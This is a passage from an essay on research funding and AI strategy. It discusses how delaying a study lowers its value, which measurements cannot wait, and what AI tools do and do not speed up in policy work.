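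In the earlier example of an invented policy, the year-long study was worth 38.1 units with a four-year window and 25.4 with a two-year one. Finishing after 18 months lowers these values to 31.8 and 12.7. Postponing the study could still make sense with the four-year window if the money saved would do enough good elsewhere, but with the two-year window, most of the chance to use the answer would be gone. The halving is also an assumption, because the tests so far used different tasks and tools and don't show a trend.

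Some data will be impossible to collect later. METR could measure how AI affected experienced developers in early 2025 because enough of them were still willing to do half of their tasks without it, but a year later many refused. A funder who wants to postpone something should therefore postpone work that relies on documents that will still exist, such as a large literature review, and pay now for measurements of things that are about to change.

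### What this speeds up in AI strategy

AI tools help strategists most with reading, sorting and recalculating. They can screen the literature on a policy, extract figures from company reports or rerun a forecasting model with new inputs. They can probably also find flaws in a long argument, which would let critics work faster. They may also speed up some narrow studies, especially experiments on AI models, which need no human participants.

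AI tools help less with the judgements that make overall answers differ. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether people would regain control after a disaster, and no literature settles that. Faster reading also couldn't have replaced METR's access to Anthropic's internal data.

With AI, the digital-rights group could probably screen the research on privacy and environmental assessments in a few days, leaving time to read the best studies before 15 January. Having AI fill in the Commission's questionnaire a hundred times might also expose some ambiguous questions, but the group would still need to ask compliance staff how they would answer.
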